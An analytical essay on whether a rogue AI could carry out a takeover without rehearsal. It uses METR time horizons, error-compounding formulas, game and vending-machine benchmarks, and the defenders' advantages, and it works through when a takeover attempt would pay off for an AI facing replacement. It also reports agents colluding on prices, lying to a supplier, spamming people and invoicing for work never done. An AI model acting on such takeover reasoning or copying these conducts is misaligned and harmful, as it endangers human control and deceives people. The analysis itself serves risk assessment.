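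AI agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examined transcripts of 63 failed runs by older and newer agents. The newer agents adapted to their mistakes much more often, while the older ones tended to repeat actions that had already failed. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. Much of a takeover plan would give little feedback, so an agent could leave mistakes uncorrected because it hadn't noticed them.

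### Mistakes with a common cause

Both formulas assume that mistakes are independent, like separate rolls of a die. But one wrong belief can cause many mistakes. If the charity's agent misunderstands a Portuguese accounting rule, it will probably mishandle every invoice the rule applies to.

A plan can be more likely to succeed than *p*^*n* suggests if its steps tend to fail for the same reason. Imagine that 5% of attempts begin with a misconception that makes every step fail, and that the other 95% contain no mistakes. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole plan, whereas *p*^*n* would give a 40-step plan a 13% chance. Multiplying average success rates therefore doesn't prove that a long plan would fail.

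Retries are much less useful when an agent has misunderstood a step. An agent that fails a step 20% of the time through bad luck will fail three independent tries in a row only 0.8% of the time, but one that has misunderstood the step will probably make the same mistake each time. Asking another copy of the model to check the work may not help either, since the copy has the same weights and could have the same misunderstanding.

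Rehearsal is valuable mainly because it exposes misconceptions. A misconception that would ruin the real attempt is likely to ruin the rehearsal too, where someone can find and correct it. Rehearsal can do little about random slips, which may happen in the real attempt anyway. An AI that couldn't rehearse would have to discover its misconceptions in some other way, such as by reading or doing similar work.

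### Measuring tasks by how long people take

Real tasks rarely divide into steps of equal difficulty, so METR measures them by how long they take people. It times software engineers on each task and uses the typical time of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate where it lacks good timings. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half, which is about four minutes for GPT-4.

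In January, METR (2026) warned that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI usually works much faster than a person.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counting the minutes that a person would need. Its success rate then falls by half over each length *T*, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life:

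chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The formula also gives the length of task that an agent can complete at any other success rate. For 80% it is about 0.32*T*, for 90% about 0.15*T*, and for 99% about *T*/69. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes.

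Ord tested his formula on METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 data. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, from which the formula predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data were. Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing at any one of them ruins the task, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

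### The newest measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

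If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. It also suggests that high reliability is achievable but arrives later. Going from 50% to 99% on tasks of a fixed length takes about six doublings of the horizon, which would have taken three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025 and would take less than two years at the present pace.

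These figures come mostly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord noted that METR's original tasks also involved no other agents and only loose limits on resources. The November update added work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one such task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. A week-long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do at a week of persuading officials.

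Exact horizons are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to narrow that range. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves.

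### Where the half-life formula fails

Opus 4.6 fits Ord's formula badly. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's curve put it at little more than one. In March, METR (2026) traced much of the difference to a few failures on very easy tasks. Fitting such failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two.

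METR found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty, and the hard ones pull the horizon down more than the easy ones push it up. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower the figure, even though 80% is a modest standard of reliability. The 2025 METR paper did not estimate 95% horizons because it had too little data.

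Ord has since withdrawn his assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a newer analysis in which the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the agent gets further into a task. That analysis replaces *t*/*T* in his formula with (*t*/*T*)^*k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is less than 1. The estimated *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. Compared with the half-life formula, a *k* below 1 means more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

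METR uses the curve 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)^β). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimates β at slightly above 1 for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The table shows the percentage chance of success that each formula gives for tasks of different lengths.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the 50% horizon | 99 | 96 | 99 |
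| One tenth | 93 | 84 | 91 |
| The 50% horizon | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Twice the horizon | 25 | 35 | 33 |
| Ten times | 0.1 | 6 | 9 |
| Fifty times | practically 0 | 0.07 | 2 |

For an agent with a horizon of one week, the last row is about a year of one person's work, and a takeover plan might well need that much or more. With a constant failure rate, the chance of success is less than one in a quadrillion, whereas METR's curve gives one in fifty. Ord reports that the curves in the last two columns fit the existing data about equally well. But they differ by a factor of about 30 at fifty times the horizon, and no tasks in the data are nearly that long. He calls horizons for 99% reliability "deeply uncertain" for the same reason.

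Extrapolating from time horizons suggests that an agent with a one-week horizon is unlikely to succeed at a year-long plan on the first attempt, and that an agent with a one-year horizon has a much better chance. But it can't show that such a plan would fail.

### Harder tasks or riskier minutes

Zhao's more basic objection is that METR's curve compares different tasks, so it can't show how the risk of failure changes during any one of them. Suppose that for a certain agent, half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds at 45% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that result would imply a 4% success rate on 16-hour tasks. The agent actually succeeds at 25% of them, nearly all from the group with the longer half-life. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent becomes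 less likely to fail as it works, although its failure rate never changes within a task.

If the risk of failure really falls as a plan proceeds, an AI with one attempt could expect the rest to go fairly well once it got through the opening steps. But the averages may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks, in which case early success is mainly a sign that the plan was one of the easier ones.

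Zhao also tested whether the same step is harder in a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received a starting number and two lists. At each step it had to multiply the latest result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. Each of the 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 attempts at the long one.

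In another run of the experiment, Qwen3-8B went wrong on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of cases when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the same weakness on longer tasks, and its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps in total. For both models, the longer lists in the prompt accounted for more of the effect than anything else Zhao varied, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

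The value of *p* in *p*^*n* can therefore fall as *n* rises, so success rates on short tasks may overstate a long plan's chance of success. Splitting up the work can help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate returned to about the level of the short version. But Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24, and an agent carrying out a real plan would have to be sure of its own intermediate results. The models were also small and did arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may differ for leading agents.

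### How often repeated runs agree

METR typically runs each agent eight times on each task, so its data also show whether an agent that fails once is likely to fail again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a system's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. That would have happened in only about 60% of cases if the runs had been independent, with the success rate that a METR-style curve predicts for a task of that length.

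An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length can do some of them nearly every time and others hardly ever. This is at least partly because some tasks are harder than others, so similar results across repeated attempts don't prove that agents keep making the same mistake. Whatever the cause, an agent that has just failed a task is likely to fail again if it starts over in the same way.

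If a takeover plan were like METR's tasks, the main uncertainty would be whether it was among the tasks the AI could do. One realistic rehearsal would resolve much of that uncertainty. Without one, an AI might be able to carry out its plan but have no good way of knowing it. This is a better argument for the objection that a takeover would need practice than the claim that success always requires practice.

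Researchers summarise repeated runs with two scores. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while pass^k counts it only if all *k* do. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task and its runs are independent, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. A high pass@k is therefore poor evidence that an agent would succeed at a plan it can attempt only once.

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which agents had an even chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which is based on single runs. If the same ratio holds for the newest models, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to about 17 hours. If runs were independent and the failure rate were constant, it would shrink to 10 hours.

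Success in all four of four runs is the right standard for a company that wants to give an agent the same job every week, but it is stricter than a takeover would require, because a takeover has to work only once. The success rate over single runs is more relevant, provided that nobody has picked the best of several runs or let the agent start again.

### One attempt made of many

Yudkowsky uses the word "oneshotness" for projects that allow only one try at the whole, even if their parts allow many. He calls it a "fallacy of composition" to conclude that a project isn't oneshot because some errors along the way aren't fatal. The Mars Observer team no doubt recovered from some errors before the one that ended the mission. In 1940, French soldiers could lose a clash with German soldiers without losing the war. But once the German army had come through the Ardennes forest, where the Maginot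 Line's fortifications were lacking, France had no time to learn from its mistake and build them.

In the repair formula, a project of this kind has a low but nonzero *q*. The small retries improve its chances, sometimes greatly, but over enough steps an unrecoverable error becomes likely.

Yudkowsky's essay is about people's attempt to make AI safe, so applying it to an AI's attempt at takeover is an inference. The inference is reasonable as far as the structure goes, because a takeover plan would be new, its tests would differ from the real event, and a serious failure could end it. However, Yudkowsky's examples show that such projects are difficult without establishing how often they fail. How far an opponent turns small errors into unrecoverable ones is a separate question.

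In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes between having only one critical try and being unable to learn from lower-stakes cases, two things people often confuse. The moon landing succeeded the first time because engineers had learned what they needed from similar enough problems. He adds that a critical try need not be dangerous. Someone who drinks a bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't.

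Carlsmith is also writing about human efforts to make AI safe, but his distinction applies well to the no-practice objection. The objection requires both that an AI would have only one attempt at the whole takeover and that it couldn't learn enough from ordinary work, simulations and small intrusions. The island agents and the models that broke into real systems had clearly learned something useful from lower-stakes practice. Nobody has measured whether such practice would be enough for a whole takeover plan, and the answer would depend on how closely the practice resembled the plan.

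He also describes ways in which people could lose control without any single plan needing to succeed. Many AI systems might seek power over a long period, without cooperating or even knowing about each other, until people could no longer correct the situation. Multiplying the probabilities of each step in one plan would be a poor way to estimate that danger, because even if some systems failed completely, the others would still add to the loss of control.

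### What chance would be enough

Crawford asked whether a rogue AI would succeed on its first try. The answer could be "probably not" and still be alarming, because the chance of success that would justify an attempt for the AI differs from the chance that should worry everyone else.

Suppose the AI values lasting control at 1, being shut down at 0, and carrying on as it is at *s*. An attempt has a higher expected value than carrying on only if its chance of success is greater than *s*. If the AI can get much of what it wants through ordinary work, *s* might be 0.3, and it would do better to carry on than to try a plan with a 10% chance of success. If it expects its developers to replace it next month, *s* might be 0.02, and the same plan would be worth trying. Waiting would be better still if the AI expected its chances to improve and didn't fear being replaced or overtaken in the meantime.

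For humans, a 10% chance of permanently losing control is a grave risk, whatever the AI stands to gain. The risk remains serious even if most AI systems would never attempt a takeover. If one in five would, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the risk from each system is 2%. The combined risk from ten such systems acting independently is about 18%.

The threshold also changes how reliable the AI has to be. The table shows the highest error rate per step at which a 40-step plan still has a given chance of success, assuming errors are independent.

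| Chance that the plan succeeds | Highest error rate if no errors are repaired | Highest error rate if four in five are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 11% | 54% |

To have a 90% chance of completing a 40-step plan without repairing any errors, an agent could make a mistake on only about one step in 380. For a 10% chance, it could make a mistake on about one step in 18, or on more than a quarter of its steps if it repaired four errors in five. For a plan of 400 steps, these error rates would have to be roughly ten times lower. Evidence that agents are unreliable over long tasks therefore counts much more against a takeover that is nearly certain to work than against one with a 10% chance.

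A low chance of success would deter an AI only if the AI knew the chance was low. An AI that overrated its own work, as some of the AgentSWE builders did in their reports, might estimate its chance at 60% when it was really 10%, and attempt a plan it would otherwise have rejected.

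## Opponents and markets whose reactions cannot be known beforehand

An AI could also misjudge its chances because it can't predict how people will react to it. Unlike the solution to a puzzle, such as an ARC-AGI-3 game, a winning strategy in a contest can stop working once someone uses it. For example, someone who notices that a friend always opens rock-paper-scissors with rock can win by playing paper, but only until the friend notices too.

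Suppose the charity that is moving to Lisbon wants to rent a particular building. The landlord won't reveal the lowest rent he would accept, and he can hold out for more if he hears that the charity has already given up its Dublin office. The charity's interest may also prompt a rival tenant to make an offer. The charity's agent could read every guide to Portuguese leases and still not know what the landlord and the rival will do next week, because they haven't decided yet. Reed's plans for a board game became almost worthless within minutes for much the same reason, and he thinks markets are just as hard to simulate.

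Opponents also make mistakes more harmful, because they can exploit a mistake before the agent repairs it. An agent that errs on 5% of steps and fails to repair a fifth of those errors completes a 40-step plan 67% of the time. If an opponent raises the unrepaired share to half, that falls to 36%. But the opponent will also make mistakes, and some may help the agent.

### Noise and long-term planning

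In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the essay that Christiano answered, Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. They compare planning to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but far enough ahead it does no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same wherever many people's decisions affect one another, so an elaborate ten-year strategy may be little better than a simple one.

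Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 0.6 for mayors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong post pointed out that this doesn't follow, because if chief executives also need other qualities, selecting for those will lower their average test score even if more intelligence always helps.

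Barak and Edelman accept that AI will be very good at short-term work, meaning work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. But they don't think these skills give AI a long-term advantage, because people can use them too. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the second wins only if its strategy is better. A takeover would similarly set an AI against people with AI tools of their own. The defenders' skills would matter as much as the attacker's, but the composition argument includes only the attacker's.

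They also expect long-term planning to be hard to train by reinforcement learning. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step attempt avoids dead ends 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step attempt does so only about once in 23,000 tries. A model training on the longer task would rarely receive any reward to learn from.

### Advantages that accumulate

Another LessWrong commenter thought the comparison with weather was wrong. A heatwave this July has little effect on the weather ten years from now, but money and technology can keep growing for a very long time. A planner who gains more of either can use it to gain more still, so the early advantage doesn't fade.

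Suppose one company grows 2% a year faster than its rival on average, and luck typically moves the gap between them by 10% in a year. After *t* years, the expected lead is about 2*t*%, while the typical effect of luck is only 10√*t*%, because good and bad years partly cancel out. If the companies start level, the better one is ahead 58% of the time after one year, 84% after 25 years and 98% after 100 years. It can build this lead by making slightly better decisions each year, without predicting anything 25 years ahead.

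Barak replied that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is chaotic and nobody can predict it. The commenter answered that fast changes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow changes it wants and work back to what to do today. Neither had measurements to support their claims. Another reader suggested that an AI with no advantage at long plans would instead use short, simple ones that relied on its strengths.

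The reply about resources shows that noise alone doesn't prevent a long-term advantage. But to build one, the AI would need an advantage each year over people with similar tools, and Barak and Edelman doubt that it would have one. Building a long-term advantage also takes time, which gives people more chances to notice what is happening.

Unpredictable reactions from opponents and markets make an elaborate takeover plan less likely to work. But they also make rehearsal less useful, since nobody can practise for events that never repeat. An AI that had never rehearsed would therefore be at less of a disadvantage, which weakens the objection that a takeover would need practice.

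### Diplomacy

Researchers have tested models against opponents that react, often in games. Diplomacy is a board game set in early twentieth-century Europe. Its seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. They can break their promises, so France might agree with England to leave the Channel empty and then send a fleet there.

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy at a human level in 2022, but it had trained on records of human games, so its success came through practice. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models with no special training for the game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The harness gave the models a description of the board in words and a list of the legal moves.

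Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best. Even so, between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Diplomacy wasn't entirely new to the models, because its rules and plenty of advice about it are online.

The models often wasted turns by ordering their units to stay put. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to encourage attacks, Devstral-Small went from winning three games out of ten as France to winning nine. Its weights hadn't changed, so it already had most of the ability it needed. However, people had found the fault by watching earlier games, so the model benefited from practice it didn't remember. An AI attempting a takeover would have no such record of failed attempts to learn from.

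In another experiment, models playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. So did claiming to have a secret command that the other players must obey, a claim few people would believe. Persuading a small model is therefore poor evidence of being able to persuade a suspicious official. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) also notes that models and people can negotiate rather differently.

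CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a later compilation of public results, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58% each and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57%. The percentages are scores on a common scale, so they don't show how often the models would beat people.

### Newly invented games

A game invented for a test avoids the problem of earlier exposure. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games. They kept 126 after discarding games that crashed, never ended or had no good strategy their methods could find. In one, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, while any other number also gives the rival points.

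The opponents were programs that had learned each game by playing against themselves for up to a million moves. They simulated 100 continuations before each move. The language models received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played each game 30 times.

o1 won 36% of its games, DeepSeek-R1 won 33% and o3-mini won 31%. Models that didn't reason at length before moving, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won less than 10%. The games were winnable, since a stronger version of the trained program beat the chosen opponent 91% of the time on average.

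This test directly measured beginners against practised opponents, and the opponents usually won. But the beginners' chances weren't negligible, and they improved greatly with better reasoning. The opponents also had an advantage that people defending against a takeover wouldn't have, because nobody has practised that defence a million times. All the models tested are now old, and the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current ones would do better.

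### A year in a simulated shop

The work that a takeover plan might involve is more like running a business than playing a board game. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. The individual tasks were simple, but the models had to keep doing them sensibly for a long time, and their results varied widely from run to run.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the other parties harder to deal with. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute worse goods, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Customers may demand refunds at any time.

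GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead in November with $16,484, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, a figure that was calculated rather than achieved by people. *MerchantBench*, a similar test based on a year of running an online shop, did include human participants, and the best of its eight models ended with 27.3% of the participants' average net assets.

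A model may already be familiar with the vending test. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it and remembered from the published paper that each product had a set sensitivity to price. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary, finishing twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs blamed the model's caution for only part of the poor result. Recognising the test evidently doesn't guarantee a good score, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how a model would perform in unfamiliar markets.

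In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the three models operating alone and competing against each other.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
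| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three made less money when they had rivals, as shops usually do when they share customers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so its skill carried over fairly well to competition with other models.

Rivals can be hard to predict even from their recent behaviour. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch on another game, in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then cut its own price to $2.14.

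Simulated suppliers may also be too trusting. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a can of soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice.

### Real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money because of mistakes and exploitable discounts. The second phase went better, but the companies had changed the model, instructions, tools and staff roles at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that agents had by then sold more than $14,000 of goods from seven real machines to over 500 people.

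Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs now has agents running larger businesses, including shops and cafés, where they hire staff and manage supplies without a human making the decisions. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, told the magazine that he didn't think people could do much better. But people did much better than models in MerchantBench, though that was a simulation.

A newer experiment comes closer to testing how AI models do when they first enter an unknown market. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models invented businesses and ran them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each and no human help. The agents could advertise but couldn't contact strangers directly. All 15 businesses lost money.

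| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first only because it spent the least. Two businesses, Claude's Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, made the most sales, with four each.

The agents couldn't have rehearsed with these customers, and their skill at building websites and writing advertisements didn't produce a profit. This supports the objection only weakly, because many human founders would also lose money in their first three days, and Andon Labs had no human founders to compare the agents with.

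Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial with fewer restrictions. Seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked them, then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 sent unwanted emails to job seekers, one of whom complained publicly. Several agents were idle most of the time, which partly explains the result.

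### Learning during a contest

The middle position depends on agents improving after a contest has started, and most of these tests don't show whether they do. The bank balance of an agent running a vending machine can rise all year without the agent learning anything, because even a constant monthly profit adds up. To measure learning, researchers would have to compare the agent's early and late decisions under similar conditions.

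*LLM Skirmish* comes close to this. Five models write programs that play matches against each other over five rounds, and from the second round on, each model can see the earlier results before it writes a new program. A model could improve without winning more often within a tournament, because its opponents may improve too. The test therefore also matches all 125 programs from five tournaments against one another, in 7,750 simulated matches.

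On that measure, Claude Opus 4.5's programs gained 20% between the first and last rounds, GLM 4.7's gained 16%, GPT 5.2's gained 7% and Grok 4.1 Fast's gained 6%. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception: its first programs already won 70% of their matches, so a model can start well without having seen its opponents play.

This is good evidence that most of these models learned something from facing opponents. But they learned between matches and could still enter the next one after losing an early match, whereas a failed first move might end a takeover attempt. Defenders could also learn from that move, and the AI would gain an advantage only if it learned more than they did.

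An agent that adapts during a contest also needs some idea of what its opponent is thinking. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about each other's beliefs, tried to anticipate each other's actions and signalled intentions they didn't mean to carry out. These skills are useful in a contest, but the opponents were again models, and reasoning about an opponent is easier than correctly judging what a person thinks or will do.

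### The defenders would be beginners too

People haven't practiced stopping a takeover any more than an AI has practiced carrying one out, so if inexperience makes failure likely, it should count against both sides.

However, defenders can make up for inexperience in ways an attacker may not be able to. There can be many of them, they can pause, and they can call for help. A bank clerk who finds a payment odd can delay it and call head office. If 50 people each had an independent 5% chance of noticing a plot, the chance that at least one would notice is 92%. But their chances might not be independent. If they all relied on the same monitoring software, one fault could mislead them all.

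Defenders also have related experience. The companies that blocked Qwen's emails had dealt with human spammers for years. If an AI can combine familiar skills to attempt something new, police officers, auditors and engineers can combine theirs to stop it.

These advantages depend on noticing the problem in time. People are unlikely to pause a system that seems to be working well, especially if their business depends on it. The Australian government didn't learn about the breach of its Medicare portal for months. An AI could also run many copies of itself, or persuade a person to act for it. One LessWrong commenter suggested that plenty of people would volunteer if it made them rich. Another thought that people with AI advisers would win others' trust more easily than an AI would, which matters in any struggle for power.

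No experiment has measured the net effect of these advantages. It probably favours the defenders most when an attempt is small and people can still do without the system, and less as organisations hand over more of their work to AI.

### A test against skilled people

The most direct evidence would come from a long contest, new to both sides, between AI agents and skilled people. In the experiments so far, the opponents were mostly other models, game-playing programs or simulated suppliers, and the real customers were mostly free to ignore the agents.

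Researchers could invent a negotiation game that lasted several weeks, keep its rules secret until the start, and recruit experienced negotiators and Diplomacy players. Each agent would play only once. With seven equally good players in each game, an agent would win about 14% of the time. If agents did at least that well over many games, that would be strong evidence that they can compete with skilled people without practising the contest. If they rarely won but similar agents that had practised the game often did, that would be strong evidence for the objection. Letting the human players pause the game and consult each other would make the test more like a real defence against a takeover.
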